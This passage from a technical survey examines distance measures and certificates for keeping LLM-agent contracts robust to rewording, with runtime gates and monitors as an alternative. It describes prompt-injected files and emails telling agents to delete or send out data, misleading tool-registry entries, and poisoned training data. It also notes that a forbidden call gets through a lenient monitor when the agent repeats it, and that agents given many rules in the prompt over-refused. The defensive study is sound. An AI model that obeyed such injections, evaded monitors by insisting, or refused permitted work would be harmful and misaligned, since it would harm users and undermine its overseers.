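The 2.4% of identical calls that GPT-4.1 did not recognise as equivalent are errors. Some of the 6.1% may be correct, since "Alice" and "alice" can be the same argument. In the last row, GPT-4.1 called all pairs of calls to different tools contradictory. That result is harder to assess, because such calls are rarely interchangeable but many are compatible, and an agent may make both in some order.

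People checked 30 pairs and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 29. Four other LLMs agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95–98% of a sample, but DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller model trained for natural language inference, agreed on 41.6%. The LLMs' agreement suggests that the labels do not depend much on which LLM supplies them, but the LLMs could all make the same mistakes.

#### Why judged equivalence need not be transitive

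A judge might accept 14:05 and 14:00 as the same starting time, and also 14:00 and 13:55, but should reject 14:05 and 13:55. The corresponding distances are 0, 0 and 1, which violate the triangle inequality.

An operator could restore the triangle inequality by defining the distance as the length of the shortest chain of judgements, but then a single mistake can connect two whole groups. With ten plans that pay Alice and ten that pay Bob, there are 100 pairs with one plan from each group. If the judge wrongly called 6.1% of such pairs equivalent, and its errors were independent, the chance of no false connections would be 0.939¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The distance between paying Alice and paying Bob would therefore almost certainly be zero.

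None of these tests included calls written to mislead the judge, so they do not measure the worst-case error that a robust contract depends on.

### Bisimulation metrics

All the distances so far start from a pair of plans or traces. Bisimulation metrics compare states instead, by asking what an agent can expect from each one. Two states are bisimilar if they bring the same immediate reward and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. The metric turns this into a number:

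d(s, t) = |R(s) − R(t)| + γ · W(P_s, P_t)

R is the immediate reward, P_s and P_t are the probability distributions over the next state, and W is the Kantorovich distance between them, calculated using d. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later differences. Although d appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one bounded solution. One can approximate it by starting with a distance of zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly, since each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

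Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for handing over water. In state s it has the water, in state t it has forgotten the water, and both states lead to the same next state, so d(s, t) = 1. Two earlier states give no reward. One always leads to s, and the other leads to t 10% of the time and to s otherwise. The Kantorovich distance between their next-state distributions is 0.1, so with γ = 0.9 the earlier states are 0.09 apart.

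This construction meets many of a robust contract's requirements. It satisfies the triangle inequality, depends on the state and accounts for random behaviour. The distance between two states is an upper bound on the difference in the total discounted reward the agent can expect from them. If the reward expresses the contract's requirements, a small distance means little of the guarantee can be lost. The distance that Desharnais and colleagues built from graded formulas is of the same kind.

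But the metric is so sensitive to timing that it can count paying one step late as a larger change than never paying. For example, the invoice agent might receive a reward of 1 for paying Alice. In one state it pays at once, in a second it makes an extra lookup and pays at the next step, and in a third it never pays. The first and third states are 1 apart. The first and second differ by 1 at the current step and by 1 again at the next step, when only the delayed payment earns the reward. With γ = 0.9, their distance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

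Stutter bisimulation relaxes this by matching one step with a series of steps that change no relevant facts. Its ordinary form determines only whether two states are equivalent, so a graded version would again need penalties for all other differences.

### Recursive Semantic Divergence

For an LLM agent, nobody can write down the probabilities of all possible next states, because each state includes the full history of messages, actions and tool results. Rewards are often missing too. Abichandani and colleagues designed Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) to get around both problems. They replace the difference in rewards with the judge's label for two actions, scored as before (0 for equivalent, 0.5 for neutral, 1 for contradictory). They replace the Kantorovich distance with an average over pairs of independent runs:

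U(s, t) = E[label(a, b)] + γ · E[U(s′, t′)]

Here a and b are the actions the agent takes in s and t, and s′ and t′ are the states that follow. The RSD of a state is U(s, s), the expected disagreement between two runs that start there. A small neural network learns to predict it from recorded runs. This prediction then serves as a reward, which trains the agent to choose actions that make its future behaviour more predictable.

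For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, the directly measured score fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox, which contains general tasks such as managing a calendar, but hardly changed on τ²-bench, which has longer airline service conversations (0.873 to 0.875). GPT-4.1 supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from learning patterns specific to GPT-4.1's judgments. That does not explain all of it, because the variation in how quickly the Qwen model made progress on ToolSandbox also fell by 27%, and this measure does not use GPT-4.1's labels.

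#### Pairing by step number

RSD compares the actions of two runs position by position. Abichandani and colleagues give the example of one run that books a hotel, then a flight, and another that books the flight first. Both end with a confirmation. The judge labels the first two pairs of actions contradictory and the last pair equivalent, so with their discount factor of 0.8, the disagreement is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

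If both runs had booked the hotel first, but one had booked a flight on the wrong day, only the second pair of actions would be contradictory. If the confirmations looked alike, the disagreement would be 0.8. The harmless reordering counts more than twice as much as the wrong flight. An extra lookup at the start can distort the score even more, because it misaligns every later action. When one run ends early, the other's remaining actions add nothing to the score, so leaving out five final tasks can count the same as leaving out one.

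#### Discounting late actions

With a discount factor of 0.9, an action twenty steps later counts about 12% as much as the current one (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). With the factor of 0.8 that Abichandani and colleagues use, it counts about 1.2% as much.

This also limits what a low score guarantees. If U is 0.1, the probability that the two runs contradict each other in their first action is at most 10%. For the action t steps later, the bound is 0.1/0.8ᵗ, which reaches 93% at t = 10 and exceeds 100% at t = 11, so from then on it excludes nothing. An agent could have a low score and still often make contradictory payments at the end of a long task.

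Raj and colleagues do the opposite, giving more weight to later differences because an agent may reasonably explore at the start but should have settled on a course by the end. This is sensible for diagnosing an agent, but it would treat an early wrong payment as less serious than a late one. A contract needs weights that depend on what an action does, regardless of the step in which it occurs.

#### A positive distance from itself

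RSD measures how much an agent varies, so by design it allows a state to have a positive distance from itself, which a metric forbids. If the care robot chooses the ascending order in 80% of runs and the reverse order in the rest, and the judge labels the different first steps contradictory, its RSD is at least 0.32 even though both orders are acceptable.

When U is used to compare two wordings that lead to the same behaviour, this baseline remains and uses up part of the margin, as with the random pairing of test runs. The Kantorovich distance would be zero in this case.

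#### Consistent failure

A robot that always forgets the water has an RSD of zero. Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. On one of their test tasks, after training on τ²-bench, the 7-billion-parameter model's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, while the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354. The agent became steadier partly by failing more often. On ToolSandbox, where the RSD score more than halved, the same model completed 16 of 64 runs (25%), compared with 19 (29.7%) before training. This difference is too small to show that the training did harm, but there is no sign that greater consistency made success more frequent.

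The judge's mistakes can also add up over a run. Abichandani and colleagues bound the resulting error in RSD by the sum of the judge's worst error on a single pair and a term for information lost in the embeddings, divided by 1 − γ. GPT-4.1 sometimes labelled identical calls contradictory, which is an error of 1, the largest possible. With γ = 0.8, the bound is then at least 5, but RSD always lies between 0 and 5, so the bound provides no information. Finer labels would not help much. Scoring 12,000 pairs from 0 to 9 instead of with three labels gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

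### Comparing many runs at once

Each distance between single traces can extend to a random agent through the Kantorovich distance. Raj and colleagues use a different method, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which suits their aim of testing whether a changed prompt alters an agent's behaviour. They run the agent several times on the original task and several times on the altered one. MMD compares the similarity of runs within each group with the similarity between the groups:

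MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent runs on the original task, y and y′ are independent runs on the altered one, and k measures the similarity of two runs. If k is 1 for identical plans and 0 for all others, the result is Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)². This is twice the measure of wording effects given earlier and, like that measure, avoids RSD's positive baseline.

A small MMD does not guarantee few violations. Suppose the original prompt leads to 1,000 good plans with equal probability, and the altered prompt leads to 1,000 bad ones, also with equal probability. Every run on the altered prompt violates the contract, yet with the same simple k, MMD² is only 0.002 because each plan has a probability of one in a thousand. Raj and colleagues' main similarity measure also counts partial matches between traces, so its values would differ, but it still measures how similar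 action sequences are, not whether they satisfy the contract.

### Agent Behavior Maps

Running every agent many times takes a lot of compute. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) ask whether one can find similar agents without running them. Their method uses a fixed collection of recorded runs. At every step, it computes the probability that each agent, given the history so far, would have taken the recorded action. An agent's position on the map is the list of logarithms of these probabilities, with the agent's own average subtracted from each. Agents are close if they are likely to take the same actions in the same situations.

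The distance on the map is meant to approximate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agents' runs. This divergence is the average, over runs of the first agent, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the first agent was to produce the run than the second. Fujikawa and colleagues prove error bounds for agents that give nearly the same probabilities to every action and mostly reach situations like those in the recorded runs.

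For eight models, they also measured the divergence directly by running each model on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and having every model score all the runs. The map ranked the 28 pairs of models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but its estimates of the divergence were typically 7.5 times too high. More recorded runs did not reduce this error.

They then placed 100 open models on a map made from 500 recorded runs and checked whether neighbours behave alike. On new ALFWorld tasks, the action sequences of a model's five nearest neighbours were closer to its own than those of other models by 0.88 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.40 for the five models closest in size and 0.65 for the five closest in success rate. The map therefore captures something about how agents act that can't be inferred from their scores. The effect was weaker in three other environments,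 between 0.26 and 0.52, and it disappeared at around the thirtieth neighbour. Each model played each task only once, so chance variation affects all these figures.

The method could be useful for contracts because KL divergence limits how much the probability of any event can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most the square root of half the divergence. If rewording a request changed the distribution of an agent's runs by a divergence of 0.02, the probability of breaking the contract could rise by at most 10 percentage points. The method also doesn't require anyone to choose edit costs. Fujikawa and colleagues use the map to compare models and the software around them, but an agent's responses to two wordings of a request could in principle be placed on the same map.

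The estimates are far too rough for this purpose. Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the divergence reaches 2, and the map's estimates for the eight models were typically off by 2,056 in the same units. KL divergence also counts harmless changes in full, so a robot that starts greeting residents with "hello" instead of "good afternoon" could use up the whole allowance.

A more basic problem is that agents can differ in actions that no recorded run contains. Suppose the recorded action is a payment to Alice, and two agents both give it a probability of 95%. One assigns the remaining 5% to asking for confirmation, and the other to paying Bob. If no recorded run contains either alternative, the agents have the same position on the map. The error bounds assume similar probabilities for every action, which excludes this case, but the recorded runs cannot be used to check that assumption.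 The method also needs the probability of a given text, which many commercial models do not provide, so Fujikawa and colleagues tested only open models.

### Comparison

"Harmless" and "violation" in this table refer to the invoice and care-robot contracts.

| Distance | Do harmless changes cost nothing? | Are violations further away than harmless changes? | Triangle inequality | Consequences and state |
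|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance of Elkoussy and Perez | No | No: wrong recipient 0.5, extra lookup 1 | Yes, but not after dividing by length | Only through the chosen costs |
| Edit distance to a specification, by Jakšić and colleagues | Yes when measuring a breach, no when measuring a margin | Yes for a breach, no for a margin | Yes for the distance between signals | Only through the chosen costs |
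| Shared actions | Reordering is free if actions have no times | No | Yes | No |
| Causal links | Reordering is free | Only if the planning model contains the rule | Yes | Partly, through conditions and effects |
| Visited states | No | Not reliably | Yes | Partly; late errors count less |
| Edit costs with free swaps and repetitions | Yes, for the changes listed as free | Yes, with suitable costs | Yes | The list of free changes can depend on the state; costs must supply the rest |
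| LLM or entailment judge | Usually | Not reliably | No | Only as far as the judge recognises them |
| Bisimulation metric | Only if the timing of rewards stays the same | Not always: late payment 1.9, no payment 1 | Yes | Yes, through rewards, but late harm counts less |
| RSD, by Abichandani and colleagues | No | No: swapped bookings 1.8, wrong flight 0.8 | Only if the judge's labels satisfy it | No |
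| Agent Behavior Maps, by Fujikawa and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |

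## Can certificates be issued for tool choices or whole plans?

Researchers have proved guarantees for outputs more complex than a label, and for several parts of an agent's behaviour. Some are worst-case proofs, which cover every input in a stated set, including any that an attacker picks from it. Others are statistical bounds on how often the agent succeeds when inputs come from a stated source, so a particular input may still fail. A contract that must survive any rewording needs a worst-case proof, but a statistical bound may be enough if the contract only has to hold with probability 0.95 for ordinary users.

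### Center smoothing

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, extend randomised smoothing to models that output boxes, images or other structured objects. Such outputs rarely agree exactly, so a vote would not work. Center smoothing uses a distance d between outputs instead:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input many times and run the model on each noisy copy.
2. Find the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. A ball consists of everything within a certain distance, its radius, of a centre.
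3. Return the centre of that ball.

A few odd outputs barely affect the result, because the ball can leave them out.

Let x be the original input and x′ any input that differs from it by at most ε₁ in ordinary Euclidean distance. Suppose that, for every such x′, a ball of radius R around the answer to x contains more than half of the outputs for x′. The theorem states that the answers to x and x′ are then at most 2R apart:

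1. The ball of radius R around the old answer contains more than half of the new outputs.
2. The new answer is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them, so this second ball has a radius of at most R.
3. The two balls' shares of the new outputs add up to more than 100%, so the balls have some point y in common.
4. Both answers are at most R from y. By the triangle inequality, they are at most 2R from each other.

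Finding R doesn't require testing every x′, because the effect of Gaussian noise is known. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the ball must contain slightly more than a fraction Φ(ε₁/σ) of the original outputs, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That fraction is 84% for ε₁ = σ and 98% for ε₁ = 2σ.

Finding the smallest ball can be very hard, so in practice the program returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The ball around it is at most twice as large as the best one, which raises the bound from 2R to 3R. The proof needs a symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so a pseudometric is enough. If the triangle inequality holds only up to a constant factor, the bound grows, reaching 10R for one measure of image similarity.

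Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on a face detector, which draws a box around each face. For the median photo out of 50, the method guaranteed that if the photo changed by up to twice the noise level, the new box would overlap the old one by at least 80% of their combined area. Each photo took one to three minutes, and the certificates hold with 99% confidence.

### What center smoothing would give for plans

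With a suitable distance between plans, center smoothing would stop equally good plans from splitting the vote. For example, the six acceptable room orders would be at distance zero from one another, so a ball of radius zero would contain them all and the method could return any of them.

With this bound, the certificate would also cover the contract whenever the returned plan's robustness margin is greater than 3R, because the plan for every covered change of the input would then satisfy the contract too. The factor of 3 makes this condition hard to meet. With the distance built from the shares of residents who get water, rooms visited on time and visits outside rest hours, three residents make the shares change in steps of one third. A good plan then has a margin of 1/3, so R would have to be below 1/9, and the only such value in steps of one third is zero. A distance with smaller steps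 could allow a larger R.

Kumar and Goldstein point out that their method does not depend on Gaussian noise, so masking could replace the noise. If each copy showed five of the caregiver's twenty words, the ball would have to contain more than 75% of the plans for the certificate to cover a change to one word.

Seferis and colleagues say smoothing usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is slow for a large model. A few thousand plans could be enough here by Kumar and Goldstein's formulas, if about 85% of them fall inside the ball.

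A worse problem is that most copies are missing at least one of the three room numbers, so the planner has to guess. Fewer than 1% of the five-word copies show all three. To certify even one changed word, a copy can show at most nine of the twenty words, and only about 7% of nine-word copies show all three numbers. The returned plan might be very stable and still send the robot to the wrong places.

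The conflict over Rooms 18 and 19 also remains, though in a milder form. A certificate for a label requires the same answer to both requests, whereas center smoothing allows the answers to differ by up to the bound. If the planner is right about both requests, the bound must be at least the distance between the two correct plans, so it is large when changing one word calls for a very different plan.

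To cover rewordings, a certificate would need noise made of rewordings, as in SemanticSmooth, and a proven overlap between the random versions of two equivalent requests, which SemanticSmooth lacks. If that overlap were at least 90%, a ball containing more than 60% of the plans would be enough.

### Certifying the reward of a whole run

Work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, offers guarantees for whole runs. Policy smoothing, by Kumar and colleagues, certifies total reward, not single actions, against an attacker who adapts during the run. The attacker's changes to the observations may have a total Euclidean size of at most B. If the agent adds Gaussian noise of strength σ and a run has some property with probability p without the attack, it has that property under attack with a probability of at least

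Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For p = 0.95, the guarantee is 87% if B is half of σ, 74% if B equals σ, and 36% if B is twice σ.

In one of their tests, the property is that a car reaches its goal within 999 steps, which has the same form as a contract on a run. In two other games, Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an unprotected agent actually got under attack. But the Pong test stopped after one point, or about 100 steps, and the certificates did not scale to a full game.

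*CROP* certifies both single actions and total reward. For single actions, it averages the agent's estimate of each action's value over noisy copies of the observation. The gap between the two highest averages gives a radius around the observation within which the agent's choice stays the same.

For total reward, CROP lets the attacker change every observation by up to ε, so the changes over H steps can add up to ε√H. One of its bounds guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the noisy agent's reward without an attack. If ε is a quarter of σ, that is the 17th percentile for 14 steps, but it falls below the first percentile for 100 steps. CROP's tree search can give tighter bounds in deterministic environments, though in Pong it certified a positive reward only against small changes. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*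 (2023) uses optimisation to look directly for a lower bound on the average reward.

All these proofs apply to changes in numbers, such as pixel brightness or a cart's speed, so they do not cover rewording "visit" as "look in on".

### Tool choices

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) studies agents that pick tools from a public registry, where strangers can publish misleading entries. In each trial of its method, LLMCert-T (originally ToolCert), an LLM invents five new tools per round for ten rounds, reacting to the agent's previous choice. The trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds. From 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the success rate at 95% confidence.

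Without the added tools, the four models tested chose correctly at least 69–75% of the time. When the added tools carried misleading labels such as "official", or when near-copies crowded out the right tool, the upper bound on correct choices was about 20%. The upper bound was 65% when the added tools asked for excessive permissions. Guaranteeing that the agent's shortlist included a suitable tool raised the upper bound for misleading labels to only 43%. The models were open and had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger agents may do better.

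The drop to 20% slightly exaggerates the effect because it compares one choice with ten in a row. But a single round of misleading labels lowered the upper bound for Llama 3.1 8B from 81% to 50%.

An upper bound can show that an agent is unreliable, but a contract needs a lower bound, which the same kind of test can supply. If an agent fails no more than 38 of 1,000 trials, an operator can show with 95% confidence that it keeps its contract at least 95% of the time.

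Yeon and colleagues also vary the wording by drawing one of five LLM-written paraphrases in each trial. The tools change at the same time, so the results do not isolate the effect of wording. The ten rounds repeat one choice for the same request, rather than following ten steps of a plan.

#### Poisoned training data

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives worst-case proofs against an attacker who tampers with training data. The method splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and chooses the output by a vote among the models. A tampered example can affect only the model trained on its part.

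Stability means that the output does not change at all, while validity means that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 260 of 500 models vote to look up an invoice, 240 vote to pay Alice and none votes to pay Bob, and each tampered example can change at most one vote. Ten changed votes could create a tie, so the lookup is certified as stable against only nine tampered examples. But the attacker would need at least 167 votes to make "pay Bob" win. Validity is closer to what a contract needs, since it rules out a forbidden action and tolerates harmless variation, but someone must first name the forbidden outputs.

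The test used 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 examples of tool use. For the median test case, an attacker would have to tamper with at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to produce a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, so many certified calls may be wrong. The model without this training chose the right tool 40% of the time. Running all the models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer.

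Ghitu and Wicker also note that the models' votes scatter on long outputs, so whole plans would get weak guarantees. The certificate does not cover rewording, because all 500 models read the new request and any number of their votes may change. *SMSR* (2026) applies the masking argument to an agent's long-term memory, and assumes that an attacker controls a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve.

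### Permission to act on a tool's result

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies whether an agent may take a proposed action when the data behind it could be slightly wrong. In the main example, an agent wants to approve a transaction after a credit check returned a risk score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 for credit checks and 0.52 for sanctions screens. The true score may differ by up to 0.10, and the record may name the wrong source.

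- If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below the limit of 0.60.
- If only the source is wrong, the score of 0.46 is below the limit of 0.52.
- If both are wrong, the score may be 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, and the approval is unsafe.

Separate certificates for the two errors would allow the transaction. CAGE checks every possible source together with the full range of scores and sends this case to a person.

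The same problem arises when an agent's request and tool results can both vary. If a rewording and a fast clock each make the care robot start four minutes earlier, either shift alone fits within a five-minute margin, but the combined eight-minute shift does not.

Delattre and colleagues tested CAGE on French rules that set different income limits for social housing in different zones. In 1,773 constructed cases, an application was safe under either error alone but not under both together. A check of the reported values approved all of these cases, while CAGE approved none. On a dataset of card transactions, CAGE could still clear 57% of decisions without human review.

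The guarantee depends on fresh data. Values for the same card drifted past the permitted error after about ten seconds. The system's rate of wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1% as it accepted older data.

CAGE does not read the request, so rewording the request cannot change CAGE's verdict on a given action and record. Rewording can still change which action the agent proposes. Delattre and colleagues list tool selection, prompt injection and multi-step execution as uncertified. They also consider it infeasible to smooth a classifier that reads an agent's whole transcript.

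### Bounding the harm in a whole run

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, place a filter between the agent and its tools and bound the probability that a run ever causes irreversible harm:

1. Engineers describe the situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent can write files" or "the user has confirmed". Each combination of facts is a state, and some states count as unsafe.
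2. Logs of earlier runs give estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, with a margin of error for each estimate.
3. A program works backwards from the last permitted step. At every state it assumes that the agent picks the most dangerous permitted action, and that the true probabilities are the worst ones within the margins of error.
4. If the resulting risk is above the operator's limit, the program forbids further actions until it is not.

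The guarantee on the final risk applies to every agent that acts through the filter, including the worst case. It holds at a chosen confidence level because it is estimated from logged data.

In a small grid world where the true risks are known, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. Baheri and Wei then tested the method in a simulated file system, where some files contained hidden instructions to delete and send data. Without the filter, the seven agents were unsafe in between 0% and 84.7% of runs. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 runs overall. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters completed 55.3% of its tasks both with and without the filter. The smallest model, at its least random setting, always began with a forbidden call and never completed a task.

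This is much closer to the guarantee a contract needs. Rewording a request in effect turns one agent into another, and the bound covers both. For the care robot, a filter that forbids entering bedrooms during rest hours would work for "visit", "look in on" and any other phrasing, and it would not need a measure of distance between requests or plans.

The bound covers only part of the contract. Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can always stop safely and hand over to a person. If the robot stops before it reaches Room 18, it has taken no forbidden action, but the resident gets no water. Counting a missed visit as harm would break the assumption that stopping is safe. A rule that depends on the request, such as which rooms to visit, also needs a reliable way to turn the request into facts the filter can check.

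The chosen facts must also include everything that affects what happens next. If earlier events can still shift the probabilities by η (the sum of the absolute differences), the bound over T steps rises by up to Tη/2. Ten steps with η = 0.02 would add 10 percentage points. Logs can show such a dependence but cannot rule it out.

*AI Harness* (2026) gives a related condition for any filter of this kind. When the filter cannot distinguish several states and the agent proposes the same action in each, a complete certificate exists only if one response is safe in all of them. For example, if the filter cannot distinguish a resident who needs water from one who must not drink, neither giving nor withholding water is safe for both.

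*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks the actual run instead of estimating a probability. For each proposed action, a program verifies one condition before the action and another after it, and joins these proofs into a certificate for the run. The program blocks the agent at the first step that fails a check.

| Certificate | What it guarantees | Changes it covers | Kind of guarantee | Effect of a reworded request |
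|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center smoothing, by Kumar and Goldstein | The output moves by a limited distance | Small numerical changes to the input | Worst case | Not covered |
| Policy smoothing, by Kumar and colleagues | Total reward, or a yes-or-no property of a run | Small numerical changes to observations | Worst case | Not covered |
| *CROP* | Single actions and total reward | Small numerical changes to observations | Worst case | Not covered |
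| LLMCert-T, by Yeon and colleagues | An upper limit on correct tool choices | Tools and paraphrases from a stated source | Statistical | Covered on average, mixed with the effect of new tools |
| Voting models of Ghitu and Wicker | A tool call, or the absence of a harmful one | Tampered training examples | Worst case | Not covered |
| CAGE, by Delattre and colleagues | One permission | A wrong source and a small numerical error | Worst case | The verdict on the same action stands, but the action may change |
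| Filter of Baheri and Wei | A limit on the risk of irreversible harm in a run | Any agent behind the filter | Worst case over agents, statistical over logs | Covered for prohibitions, not for duties |

### Replacing one wording with another

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) directly addresses rewording for systems that write computer programs. Such a system interprets a prompt, generates a program, checks it and decides whether to use it. At each stage, an engineer decides which results count as equivalent. For example, two programs might be equivalent if they return the same output for every input. The distance between two wordings is half the sum of the absolute differences in each group's probability under the two wordings, where a group is a set of equivalent results. Variation within a group therefore does not increase the distance.

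Each stage also has a defect, which is the largest distance between its results for any two equivalent inputs. Priami proves that the total defect is at most the sum of the stages' defects. If two wordings lead to interpretations that are 0.02 apart, the planner has a defect of 0.03 and the later stages have none, then the probability of any final outcome that respects the groups changes by at most 0.05. A contract that held with probability 0.95 would still hold with probability at least 0.90. Bensalem and colleagues want a robust contract to weaken gradually in this way.

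The hard part is to find the defects. A defect is a maximum over all equivalent inputs, while a test covers only the pairs that someone tries. Priami's sampling formula requires

N ≥ (m² / 2τ²) · ln(4mM/δ)

runs of each wording, where m is the number of groups, M the number of pairs, τ the permitted error and δ the chance of being wrong. To compare one pair to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, about 4,100 runs are enough if the only groups are "keeps the contract" and "breaks it". With 50 groups of plans, the formula requires over 4 million.

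For a single pair of wordings, an operator could skip the stages and measure how often each wording leads to a broken contract. The sum over stages becomes useful when someone can prove a defect for all inputs, which Priami considers possible for stages without randomness. For example, if the caregiver ticked rooms and times on a form, equivalent orders could always produce the same instructions for the planner. Nobody has such a proof for free text interpreted by a language model, and Priami does not claim that any particular model treats paraphrases alike.

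## Can contracts for agents be kept stable without a distance?

Some rules can be enforced without proving that the planner treats two wordings alike, as Baheri and Wei showed for prohibitions with their filter. The caregiver's words affect a resident only through what the robot does, so a program that checks every action before it happens can ignore the words.

### The rest-hours rule at the door

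The care home's rule can be written as □(enter(r) → ¬rest(r)), which means that the robot never enters room r during that room's rest hours. To enforce it, engineers place a gate between the planner and the motors. When the planner sends a command to enter a room, the gate checks the clock and the room's schedule, and passes the command on only outside rest hours.

The rule then holds for every phrasing of the request:

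1. Take any request w, and let the planner respond with any series of commands.
2. The robot enters a room only if the gate passes the command.
3. The gate passes the command only outside that room's rest hours.
4. So no entry during the run breaks the rule.

The argument doesn't depend on w, on the planner's random choices or on which model does the planning. In the robust contract's terms, the bound κ(ε) is zero for every ε, so nobody has to measure ε. The contract for this rule also no longer needs an assumption about tested wordings, so "look in on" cannot void it.

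In the earlier example, "Kindly visit" moved the first two visits into rest hours. The gate would keep the robot out of Rooms 12 and 15 at those times and let it enter only Room 18.

The proof holds only if the planner can move the robot solely through the gate, and the gate's clock and schedule are correct. The gate must also account for the delay between the check and the entry. If rest hours start at 13:00, a command checked at 12:59 could take the robot through the door at 13:01, so the gate must use the latest possible arrival time or check again at the door.

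Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, build this requirement into the check. Their agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, showing that the contract's conditions hold throughout the call, whatever the result. With a travel budget of 2,000 euros, for instance, the agent can choose its own bookings but must prove that each one keeps the total within the budget, fees included. The conditions then hold for every agent, even a malicious one. In one example, an email tells the agent to send a passport to an unapproved address. The system rejects the call because of the address, without having to recognise the email as an attack.

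### Contracts over tool calls

ContrAgent, the monitor by Xiao and colleagues, applies the same idea with simpler checks. Engineers write temporal-logic rules about facts a program can read from the tool calls, such as which tool the agent calls, its arguments and how often the agent calls it. One example requires approval before a refund and limits the amount to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes $50, the monitor rejects the call before the refund happens and shows the agent which rule the call would have broken.

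They tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Written procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% |
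| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the rules in the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. Rules in a prompt are text, so their effect depends on how well the model interprets them. They also made the stronger model too cautious. It completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two rules, but only 18% with ten or more.

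These tests varied the model but not the wording of the requests. The argument about the gate covers both kinds of variation if the rules refer only to tool calls and facts that do not depend on the request's wording. ContrAgent also allows rules that match patterns in the user's text, and a paraphrase can change whether such a rule applies.

### Why a gate cannot finish the task

Like Baheri and Wei's filter, a gate can enforce prohibitions but not duties. The agent breaks a prohibition by taking an action, which the gate can refuse. It doesn't break a duty such as "water eventually arrives" while the run continues, because the robot could still deliver the water. When the agent is about to stop, ContrAgent lists its unfinished duties and prompts it to complete them. If the agent doesn't, the monitor records a failure. With a deadline of 15:00, the failure is definite at that time, but the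 gate still has no command to refuse.

Completion also depends on how the agent responds to a refusal. In SOPBench's healthcare domain, the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 83% under ContrAgent, because the agent did not try again after being told that a call was blocked, although it was free to. The weaker model completed only 68% of permitted tasks overall, although ContrAgent prevented as many forbidden ones as before.

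Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of enforcing rules written in AgentLTL, their specification language for tool calls. Seven models had to follow procedures built from simple arithmetic tools, and each run received the compliance score described earlier. The milder method blocks a call with a warning, but lets it through if the agent repeats it. This method raised the average score for five of the seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went from 0.60 to 0.87.

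The stricter method ends the run after three violations of the same rule. It reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score to 0.53, and three of the seven models scored lower than with no enforcement. (Elkoussy and Perez write that it was the worst setting for four models, but their figures show three.) A run that ends early fails the rules that require the remaining steps. The milder method worked better on average, but it guarantees nothing, because an agent can get a forbidden call through by insisting.

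They also warn that stopping partway can do harm. If the robot takes a resident's empty glass to the kitchen and rest hours begin before it returns, the gate keeps it out and she has no glass. A contract needs a rule for such cases, for example that the robot should call a nurse.

### Accepting a class of outcomes

Plans can differ in many harmless ways, and one reason to want a distance is to treat such plans as equivalent. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, handles this by having the contract describe a class of acceptable outcomes, any of which satisfies it. Using tools in a different valid order is not a failure unless the contract requires a particular order.

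One of Song's examples allocates 1,300 kilowatts of demand to two data centres with capacities of 1,000 and 500. The test checks that the amounts add up to 1,300 and that neither exceeds its centre's capacity. It doesn't compare the answer with a reference split, so 800 and 500 is as good as 1,000 and 300. The care home could likewise check only the times and rooms of its three visits, which would make all six orders acceptable.

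To account for randomness, Song requires an agent to pass every one of several repeated runs. An agent that keeps a rule in 95% of independent runs passes five in a row only 77% of the time. The method also counts unnecessary refusals, so an agent cannot do well by handing every case to a person.

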